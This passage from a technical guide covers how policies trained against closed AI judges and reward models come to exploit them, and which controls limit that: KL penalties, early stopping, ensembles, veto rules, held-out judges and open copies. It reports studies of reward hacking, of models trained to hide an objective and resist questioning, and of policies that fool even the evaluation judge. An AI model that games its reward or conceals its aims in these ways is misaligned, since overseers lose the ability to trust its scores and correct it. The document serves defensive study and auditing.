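| URM | 12.9% | 6.43 | −0.11 |
| QRM | 30.3% | 2.44 | 1.42 |

All four models penalized the keyword in the pairs but gave higher average scores to the policy's responses that contained it than to those without it. The share of selected responses with the keyword rose as N grew.

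Both results can be true because the pairs hold quality constant, while the policy's own responses vary in quality. In the pairs, the keyword lowered Skywork's score by about 4.5 points on average. In best-of-N, responses with the keyword scored about 31 points higher. If the two effects add, the better quality of those responses raised their scores by about 35.6 points, far more than the keyword lowered them. The reward model selected responses for their quality, and the better ones tended to contain the keyword.

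Reinforcement learning had a stronger effect, raising the share of responses with the keyword from 19% to 100%. The team had trained the reward model used here on rankings of the policy's own responses, and it favoured the response with the keyword in 76.9% of matched pairs.

The team engineered this link between keyword and quality, and leaves open whether such links arise in normal training. Even when responses with the keyword were only slightly better, best-of-16 raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%, but the share did not rise when responses with and without the keyword were about equally good.

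Matched pairs are still the right test of whether a judge has a bias. To find out whether a feature will spread, a user also needs responses from the actual policy. The user can then compare how common the feature is among random responses and among the best of 16. If it is much more common among the best, a different judge may not help, and the user would probably have to change the policy's outputs, for example by fine-tuning the policy on good responses that lack the feature.

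### Penalising distance from the starting policy

The standard control subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If π is the policy in training and π₀ the starting policy, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The second term is the same Kullback-Leibler divergence that ARGO uses, here between two policies, and β is its weight. For a single prompt, the best policy under this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

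Suppose a policy can give only two answers to a prompt. It starts out giving a concise answer 90% of the time and a padded one 10% of the time, and the judge scores the padded answer 0.5 points higher. The best policy multiplies the odds of padding by e^(0.5/β):

| β | Share of padded answers | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 45% | 0.41 |
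| 0.1 | 94% | 1.96 |

The bias has little effect under a strong penalty but dominates under a weak one. But the table would look the same if the padded answer really were better, because the penalty limits all change, good or bad. To compute the penalty, the trainer needs the policies' probabilities, which means also running the starting model on every response, but needs nothing from inside the judge.

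If β is too low, the divergence and the reward keep climbing while an independent measure of quality stays flat or falls. If β is too high, all three stay flat. No single limit on the divergence suits every judge. In the runs where Wang recorded divergence, the 0.5B policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 against the 3B judge at a divergence of 5 to 7, and the 1.5B policy reached it against the 7B judge at 13 to 16. A limit of 10 would have stopped the 1.5B policy before that point, but not the 0.5B policy.

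There is little recent evidence on how much the penalty slows hacking. Neither Wang nor Lyu and colleagues used one in training, so hacking may take longer in runs that include it. The penalty does not always prevent hacking, though. Hahm and colleagues include it in their stated training objective, and their policy still ended up using the keyword in every response.

### Stopping early

Early stopping limits how much training can exploit the judge's errors. It requires only saved checkpoints and a way to choose between them, but it gives up any improvement that further training would have brought.

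The training reward can't be used to decide when to stop training. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, it was highest at or near the final checkpoint. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the policy's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the score was still improving at the end of training, so stopping at step 200 would have lost part of the gain.

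The team also found a signal for when to stop training that requires no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten responses to each of 300 questions, and compare the probabilities the policy assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In each run, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the scores of the three stronger judges, and the best checkpoint by this measure was within 100 steps of the best by their scores. The measure uses the policy's probabilities, so it works with a closed judge. But it tracks only how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it would probably miss faults in the rubric itself.

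An AI agent can also search the training logs for signs of hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues gave one the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores from their six hacked runs, but not how the scores were split between quality and bonus. The agent compared early responses with late ones and flagged all six runs. Its estimate of when hacking began was within 16 steps in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth. Simpler monitors that read each step separately missed three of the six. Each run had only one planted bias, so real logs would be harder to read.

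Stopping early doesn't help if the judge's signal is poor from the start. In Wang's weakest combinations, the policy never improved on new problems, so the best checkpoint was the starting one.

### Capping and reshaping rewards

A cap replaces the score r with min(r, c). If c is 3, a response that scores 5 earns the same reward as one that scores 3. This removes the incentive to seek extreme scores, where the reward model has seen few examples, but it also leaves real improvements above the cap unrewarded. A cap doesn't stop the policy from learning a trick that raises scores below it. When that happens, the training curves show the share of responses at the cap rising while independent quality scores fall.

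None of the 2026 judge-hacking studies tested a cap directly, but several used bounded rewards, and these did not prevent hacking. Wang passed each judge's score through a sigmoid, which keeps it between 0 and 1, and every combination still reached a fooled fraction of at least 0.37. Shrinking the rewards does even less under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change unless a separate penalty is also applied.

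Yang, Guo and colleagues drop a random 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step and compute the reward from the rest. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. For example, a policy that learns to open every answer with a tidy summary gets no reward for it on steps that drop the "well organised" criterion.

With half the criteria dropped, Sonnet's average score for the 8B policy late in training was 30.1% on medical questions (28.2% without the method) and 57.4% on science questions (50.4% without it). The peak scores were almost the same, so the benefit came from a slower decline. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the method. The team ran each setting once, so the small medical gain could be partly luck.

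The method requires no extra judge calls, because the judge grades the whole rubric anyway. Dropping too many criteria is harmful. At a 60% drop rate, the medical result was slightly worse than with no dropping. Near-duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same thing, dropping each with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Dropping such criteria as a group fixes this and further improved Sonnet's scores on both subjects. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses lowered the late medical score to 27.0%.

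### Combining several scorers

An ensemble scores each response with several models, so that a policy has to exploit errors in more than one. Suppose three reward models give a padded response 2.6, 2.4 and 0.8, and a concise one 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8. The padded response has the higher average, 1.93 to 1.90, but the lower minimum, 0.8 to 1.8. Taking the minimum is safer when a policy exploits an error that most of the models share, but it also means that one model's error can give a good response a low score.

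Before combining scalar reward models, the user should standardise their scores. In Hahm and colleagues' best-of-N test, Skywork's scores had a standard deviation of 15.2 and SARM's had one of 0.04, so a plain average of the two would rank responses almost exactly as Skywork does alone.

Cost is the main obstacle with closed judges. One of Lyu and colleagues' runs involved scoring 76,800 responses. At the earlier estimate of 5.6 cents per call, such a run would cost about $4,300 with one frontier judge and $12,900 with three.

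In 2024, Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles reduce over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. WARM, another method from that year, averages the weights of several reward models into one, so it cannot be used with closed models. When Hahm and colleagues tested WARM with their engineered policy, the keyword still spread to every response. Two other robust designs limited the keyword to 59% and 67% of responses but improved quality much less.

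When a policy exploits one member of an ensemble, that member's score diverges from the others, which is easy to see if the user plots each score separately. When the policy exploits an error that the members share, all the scores rise together. Shared errors limit judge panels in the same way. All four outside reward models gave higher average scores to responses with the keyword, so combining them would probably not have stopped the keyword from spreading.

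### Rules that can veto a reward

A veto is a mechanical check that overrides the judge, for example by giving the lowest reward to any response that is empty, has the wrong format or cites a source that doesn't exist. It takes little compute, and a policy can't get past it with persuasive writing. Wahi recommends that a mechanical rejection always outrank an AI judge's approval. The advice is about systems that rewrite prompts, but the reasoning also applies to training. In one early prototype, an optimiser replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing ratings, so the software filled in a default of 3 for everything. These defaults happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's own ratings had been, so the system promoted the placeholder as an improvement. A rule that rejected unreadable output would have caught the failure.

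A veto blocks only the patterns that someone has written a rule for. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs, each with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy's first exploit was the same as before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, and it exploited a different one only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. A fixed list of rules is also unlikely to cover all the text that people can write deliberately to win a judge's approval.

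The main drawback is that the rules can reject good responses. Lyu and colleagues tested their rules on 12,500 correct reference solutions and none were rejected, which is a sensible check to run before training. During training, it helps to plot the share of responses that each rule rejects. A fall to zero is a good sign only if independent quality scores are also rising. If the reward keeps rising but those scores don't, the policy has probably found a loophole that the rules don't cover.

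### A separate judge and human samples

All of these controls need an independent measure of quality, usually a second judge that never contributes to the reward and is preferably a stronger model from another company. This judge shows when to stop or change something, though it does not limit hacking by itself. Yang, Guo and colleagues used theirs only for periodic checks because it cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge. A simple rule, which Wahi uses for prompt optimisation, is to raise an alarm whenever the training score goes up and the held-out score does not.

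The second judge should sometimes score responses without the training rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained on medical questions with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, three held-out judges applying the rubric preferred the trained policy to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubric put about 90% of its weight on things a response should contain and less than 9% on errors or things to avoid, which may explain why the policy learned to add material.

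A held-out judge can also share the training judge's weaknesses. In Wang, Hao and colleagues' instruction-following runs, the policy that learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the planted bias. But the self-praising policy scored higher on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark with an AI judge, by 10.5 to 8.5. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which policies trained against reasoning judges also fooled the separate judge meant to measure true quality. In this case, both judges' scores rise, so only human evaluation can reveal the problem.

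The human sample can be modest. If raters compare 200 pairs of responses, each with one from an early checkpoint and one from a late checkpoint, the win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a shift of seven points or more would be distinguishable from noise. The prompts should be new, and the raters should not see the training rubric or know which checkpoint wrote which response. The team should save a separate set of human comparisons for the final check, as it would when tuning a judge's prompt.

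## Open copies and arranged access to internals

The methods described so far work around a closed judge's faults without changing the judge. A user who wants to inspect or repair the judge's internals has to replace it with an open model, train an open copy of it, or arrange access with the provider. Each option requires money, time or trust, so it helps to know how much an output-only audit misses.

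### What output-only audits miss

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made the general case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Auditors can test only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so their findings depend on which inputs they thought of. A developer who knows the tests can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. A failed test also gives few clues about the cause.

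One of their examples is a model that panders to its users' politics. An auditor who sees only outputs can collect cases where the model did or didn't adapt its answers. An auditor who also has the hidden states could train a classifier on them to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If the classifier failed, that would be stronger evidence than the collected cases that the model doesn't pander, although a better classifier might still succeed.

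In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) measured how much the two kinds of audit can differ. They asked small open-weight models to rate loan applicants as good or bad credit risks, and tested for gender bias in three ways. They changed the gender stated in the application, replaced it with a male or female first name, or removed it and moved the model's hidden state along a direction that represents gender. The table shows how much gender changed the predicted chance of a bad rating, in percentage points. A negative number means the chance was higher for men.

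| Model | Stated gender | First name | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 |

In the stated-gender test, Llama looks almost unbiased and Fin-Llama3 looks biased in the opposite direction. But the name test, which also uses only outputs, came much closer to the steering result, so a poor choice of input explains part of what the first test missed. Auditors of a closed judge should try several ways of expressing a suspected feature before concluding that it has no effect.

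The steering figures are slopes (the change in the output per unit of steering), so they aren't strictly comparable with a gap between two groups. They can also depend on the data used to find the steering direction. In a test of whether a legal model more often convicts defendants who speak African American English, changing the dialect raised convictions by 2.9 points, while one steering direction gave 19.7 and another gave 4.6.

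### An auditing game with mixed lessons

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams of researchers the harder problem of working out what was wrong with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Marks and colleagues had trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They had then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

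| Team | What the team used | Researcher-hours | Found the objective? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Internals and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Internals and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Queries and training data | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Queries only | More than 70 | No |

Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. The training data seem to have mattered at least as much as access to the model's internals, since Team 3 had the weights but never used them. It got the model to mention reward models by writing the start of the model's replies, and it found the invented documents by searching the training data. These data were unusually helpful, because some of the documents described the biases outright. The hours are a rough guide at best, because there were only four teams and they differed in size and skill.

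In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B. Once the model had learned to resist questioning, their query-based techniques almost never revealed the objective. They found an internal feature that was active when the model exploited a bias, but they didn't run another auditing game, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't already know the objective.

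*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, found less benefit from access to internals. It planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, in each of 56 models and had an AI agent investigate. With ordinary chat, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used only outputs, raised this to 58.0%. It had another model write many varied passages for the target to continue. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools that read or changed the internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained more strongly against confessing, these tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. Some tools gave the agent false leads.

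These results may overstate what users of closed models can achieve. The three best tools all control the raw text that the model continues, either by dropping the chat format or by writing the start of a reply. Chat interfaces generally don't allow the first method, and Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't allow the second. An outsider may therefore get results closer to those from ordinary chat.

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that how much access to internals helped depended on the bias. The researchers planted demographic biases in medical models and scored an AI auditor's reports from 1 to 5. All three internal tools helped with a bias towards low doses for Asian patients. For a bias towards aggressive treatment of young patients, steering the model towards honesty lowered the auditor's score by 0.21. Audits without internals did best when the model's written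 reasoning mentioned the bias (correlation 0.79). Providers now hide most of their models' written reasoning, so users of closed judges have lost some of this advantage.

None of these studies audited a reward model or a judge, and several used models that, unlike ordinary reward models, were trained to keep secrets. The closest evidence about judges comes from Xu and colleagues, whose predictor of unreliable verdicts worked much better with hidden activations than with text alone. Together, the studies suggest that internals sometimes help to find a bias, but that good queries or training data can help as much or more. The case for using internals is stronger when the aim is to repair the model.

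### Switching to an open-weight model

The simplest way to get a judge's weights is to use a judge whose weights are public. A user can run matched-pair tests on several open models, pick the one with the fewest problems, and correct the remaining problems using the methods in "Why editing a reward model requires its weights". Judges other than scalar reward models can be edited too. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) describes internal directions that can be used to locate position and length bias in open-weight judges and switch it off.

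The user has to run the open model themselves or pay a host that allows edits. At 16-bit precision, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take about 16 gigabytes of memory, and those of a 70-billion-parameter model take about 140. An open model isn't necessarily more biased than a closed one. In JudgeBiasBench, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model was about as sensitive to biases overall as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

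However, an auditor can learn very little about the closed judge by auditing its replacement. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers, but only 0.07 between a frontier judge and an open-weight one. The open judges mostly made mistakes on different pairs than the frontier judges did. Someone who has to report on a particular closed judge, for example because a leaderboard depends on it, needs a model that makes the same mistakes.

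### Training an open copy

An open copy is an open-weight model trained to reproduce a closed model's scores or verdicts. The idea predates AI judges. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, trained simple, readable models to imitate secret risk scores, including COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They trained a second readable model on what actually happened, and looked for differences between the two. For a judge, the same approach has five steps:

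1. Collect prompts and responses like those the judge will score, plus matched pairs for any suspected biases. Set some prompts aside for testing.
2. Get the closed model's scores or verdicts. If it is a pairwise judge, submit every pair in both orders.
3. Add a reward head to an open base model and train it to reproduce the closed model's preferences.
4. Train a control from the same base model on the same responses, but with human choices as the labels.
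5. Look for preferences that the copy has and the control lacks.

The copy can be trained to minimise the same Kullback-Leibler divergence as ARGO, so it learns the strength of each of the closed model's preferences as well as the direction. The target probability is calculated by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the score gap for a scalar reward model, or by taking the share of repeated calls in which the first response wins for a judge that returns only verdicts. Unlike ARGO's written rubrics, the copy has weights that auditors can inspect and edit.

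The verdicts needed to train a copy can be cheap. *How2Everything* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 73,000 GPT-5 verdicts about how-to instructions. At the quoted price of about $15 per 7,000, those verdicts would have cost roughly $160. At the earlier estimate for Claude Fable 5.2, the same number of comparisons would cost about $4,100. On a human-labelled test set, the copy agreed with GPT-5 90.5% of the time and with the human majority 80.5% of the time. The team then used the copy as a reward for training.

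### Measuring how good a copy is

A copy can agree with the original evaluator at a high rate and still be useless. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) used about 40,000 verdicts to copy an AI evaluator of school test questions. The evaluator passed 93.3% of questions, and the copy agreed with it about that often by passing nearly all of them. The copy caught only 8.3% of the questions that the evaluator had failed.

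A version trained on the evaluator's full reasoning caught 63.1% of the failures, but only 15.2% of the questions it flagged were ones the evaluator had failed. In a batch of 1,000 questions with 67 failures, it would catch about 42 and wrongly flag about 236, so it would agree with the evaluator on only 74% of the batch. A user should therefore report agreement separately for passes and failures.

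For an audit, the copy also has to be wrong where the closed model is wrong. Suppose people label 1,000 pairs:

| | Closed judge is right | Closed judge is wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Copy gives the same verdict | 830 | 70 | 900 |
| Agreement | 98% | 47% | 90% |

The copy looks good overall, but it reproduces the judge's errors no more often than chance. It has mostly learned to pick good responses, which a model trained on human labels could do without any data from the closed judge. The control in the fourth step provides a baseline. If the control reproduces 40% of the judge's errors and the copy reproduces 47%, the copy has learned very little of what makes the judge unusual.

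The user can also run the same matched pairs through both models, because a copy used to help explain a length bias should have a length bias of about the same size. The user should also repeat some of the original calls to measure how consistent the closed judge is. If it gives the same verdict on only 94% of repeated pairs, no copy can be expected to match its verdicts much more often than that.

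### What a copy inherits

A copy trained on a model's verdicts learns the biases in them. Hahm and colleagues trained several kinds of reward model, including three designs meant to be robust, on rankings that favoured responses containing the keyword "AI". All of them learned the preference, choosing the response with the keyword in 62.6% to 96.8% of matched pairs.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found that a handful of verdicts can be enough to pass a judge's fault on to a model. Yue and Vance trained policies, not judges, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", and rewarded answers according to an AI judge's verdicts. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the Llama model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before. Replacing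 a different judge with a fixed list of its rejections produced the same pattern of refusals, so the verdicts alone were responsible.

The team then edited a copy of a more lenient judge's rejections. Accepting all 12 answers left the refusal rate at 5%, and rejecting all 12 raised it to 90%. Anyone who trains on stored verdicts can correct them this way without changing the judge, if they know which verdicts are wrong. With a stricter list, Llama still refused 31% of questions about these capitals after the team had accepted all 12 answers, so correcting a few verdicts doesn't undo the effect of a judge that rejects too much overall.

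The trained models also exaggerated their judges' biases. Llama refused most of the prompts about former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. A copy of a judge might exaggerate a bias in the same way, so the size of the bias in the copy is only a rough guide to its size in the original. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the exaggeration, which is a good reason to measure agreement for each type of prompt.

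Other biases come from the base model, as Christian and colleagues found with Llama and Gemma. A preference in a Llama-based copy may therefore come from Llama rather than from the closed model. If a second copy built on a different base model has the same preference, the closed model is the more likely source.

A copy can also lack faults that the original has. *JudgeLM* (2023) describes an open judge that was trained on GPT-4's judgments but was more consistent than GPT-4. This consistency is useful if the copy replaces GPT-4, but it hinders an audit because the copy does not show where GPT-4 contradicts itself. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) found that judges fine-tuned on a single task turn into classifiers for that task and generalise poorly. A copy trained on chat responses is therefore weak evidence about how the original evaluates code.

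### Whether findings transfer back to the original

No published study appears to have found or repaired a bias in an open copy and then shown that the result held for the closed original. The nearest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who identified ten formatting features in one open Skywork reward model and switched them off in five other open reward models with the same Llama base. The table shows the average changes across those five models, in percentage points.

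| Where the features came from | Hard part of RM-Bench | Whole benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model itself | +6.9 | +0.3 |
| The Skywork model | +12.1 | −3.1 |

The borrowed features reduced the formatting bias, but they also removed information that the other models' accuracy depended on. One model's accuracy on easy pairs fell from 91.9% to 54.2%. The test also required every model's weights, and a closed judge may be built on a completely different base model.

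Findings from one model have sometimes transferred to another with different weights. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who optimised a prompt against an open model and then tried it on the closed one. Those attacks were meant to get past safety training, so they don't establish that scoring biases transfer. But they do suggest that an auditor could look for biases inside a copy, then test each one on the original with fresh matched pairs. Because the evidence then comes from the original, the only harm from a poor copy is wasted calls to the original.

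A repair is harder to carry over, because nobody outside the provider can edit the original. In principle, a user could borrow the size of the correction from the copy:

$$r'_{\text{closed}}(x) = r_{\text{closed}}(x) - \left[r_{\text{copy}}(x) - r'_{\text{copy}}(x)\right]$$

If the closed model scores a response 3.1, and an edit lowers the copy's score from 2.9 to 2.3, the corrected score is 3.1 − 0.6 = 2.5. The copy supplies an internal measurement, where an outsider would otherwise have to use a substitute such as a word count. The two models must use the same score scale and have the bias to about the same degree. This use of a copy is apparently untested, so it needs at least as much checking as the corrections in "Correcting scores after the model has given them".

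### Terms of service

The provider's contract may forbid a copy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all restricted the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models. A small judge used for internal audits might not count as a competing model, but a chatbot trained against that judge might. Terms differ between providers and change over time, so a user should read the current ones and get written permission if in doubt. Researchers publish copies of closed judges, but this doesn't prove that the terms allow it.

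Providers may also be able to detect a copy. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) describes a test in which the owner of a closed model submits questions that the suspected copier may have sent, and an auditor checks whether the published model learned from the answers. The auditor needs only the published model's output text or token probabilities. The test produces a p-value, which is evidence of copying rather than proof.

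### Asking the provider to run the test or the edit

A provider can run an outsider's test and share only the results. Casper and colleagues describe one arrangement in which auditors get full access to a mock model and mock data, use them to write their tests, and send the code to the provider to run on the real model and data. For a reward model, an open model with a similar structure could serve as the mock.

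An auditor could calculate the effect of an edit to a reward head without seeing the weights or any hidden states. As shown earlier, the edit subtracts α(w·v)(v·h(x)) from the score, where v is the direction of the bias. The auditor could send matched pairs for the provider to use in computing v. For each response, the provider would then return the usual score and one extra number, the product (w·v)(v·h(x)). The auditor could then choose α and calculate the edited scores. For the good response in the earlier toy example, the provider would return 1.4 and −0.44, which gives an edited score of 1.84 when α is 1.

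This exposes far less than the 4,096 numbers in a typical hidden state. But each new direction reveals a little more about the model, and an auditor who could request thousands of them might be able to reconstruct the reward head. The provider would therefore want to limit how many directions one auditor can request.

The auditor still has to trust that the provider used the right model and reported every result. The auditor can rely less on that trust by holding back half of the matched pairs. If the provider says it has applied an edit to the live model, the auditor can submit those pairs through the ordinary interface to see whether the bias has shrunk, along with a set of ordinary pairs to see whether the edit damaged anything else. These tests can't confirm how the provider made the change.

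No provider appears to have publicly applied an outsider's edit to a closed reward model. The closest equivalent is fine-tuning through an interface, such as the OpenAI service for GPT-3.5 that Casper and colleagues cite. Customers can use fine-tuning to train away a bias, though less precisely than by editing one direction, and OpenAI is now closing its self-serve fine-tuning service.

### Remote access, secure hardware and on-site audits

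With remote access, the auditor runs experiments on the internals while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if the auditor can run any analysis but can't copy the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research project, already lets researchers read and change the hidden states of large models it hosts. Those models have public weights, so the project shows that the interface works but not that it can keep private weights secure.

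Keeping the weights secret is difficult because internal data can reveal them. As explained earlier, a few thousand hidden states and their scores can reveal the whole reward head. Some providers might accept this because the rest of the model would remain hidden. Casper and colleagues suggest a process in which a provider can object to a particular request and a third party settles the dispute.

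Secure hardware can hide the weights from the auditor and the test pairs from the provider, so the provider can't prepare for them. Some processors keep a model and its data encrypted in memory while the model runs, and produce a signed record of the software they loaded. This record can show which model file ran, but not whether the provider uses the same file to serve customers. With a scalar reward model, the auditor can check this by sending the same few hundred responses through the public interface. If the file is the same, the scores should match almost exactly.

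The alternative is to let auditors examine the model at the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues propose secure rooms for this, and point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. Financial auditors also see confidential records, under non-disclosure agreements, common professional standards and rules against conflicts of interest. An auditor in a secure room could use every method that a developer can, including retraining the model, and could also ask for the preference data, since access to the training data was decisive in the auditing game.

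Developers have little reason to offer this access voluntarily, so it may depend on the law. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through interfaces or other technical means, including source code. A reward model that a company uses only in its own training may fall outside these powers. In the United States, the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's December 2026 article "The strongest AI bills yet". Neither would give access to an ordinary customer whose AI judge is biased.

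### Comparing the routes

| Route | Main cost | What stays secret | What it can prove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open replacement | Running the model and auditing it | Nothing needs to | That a repair works in the replacement |
| Open copy | Thousands of verdicts, plus training | The closed model's weights | Nothing about the original until matched pairs confirm it |
| Tests or edits by the provider | Negotiation and the provider's time | The weights, and any pairs the auditor holds back | That the scores changed, but not how |
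| Remote access | Building and policing the interface | Most of the weights | Causes inside the model, as far as the interface allows |
| Secure hardware | Specialised equipment and setup | The weights and the test data | The same, and which model file ran |
| On-site audit | Staff, travel and legal agreements | Whatever the agreement protects | The most, especially with training data |

A team that is free to change judges will usually do best with an open replacement, because it can repair the judge and check the result without anyone's permission. A team that must keep the closed judge can start with matched pairs, and train a copy only if those leave a bias unexplained and the contract allows it. Negotiated access makes more sense for a regulator or a very large customer. Even then, a provider can more easily agree to share one extra number per response than its model's hidden states.
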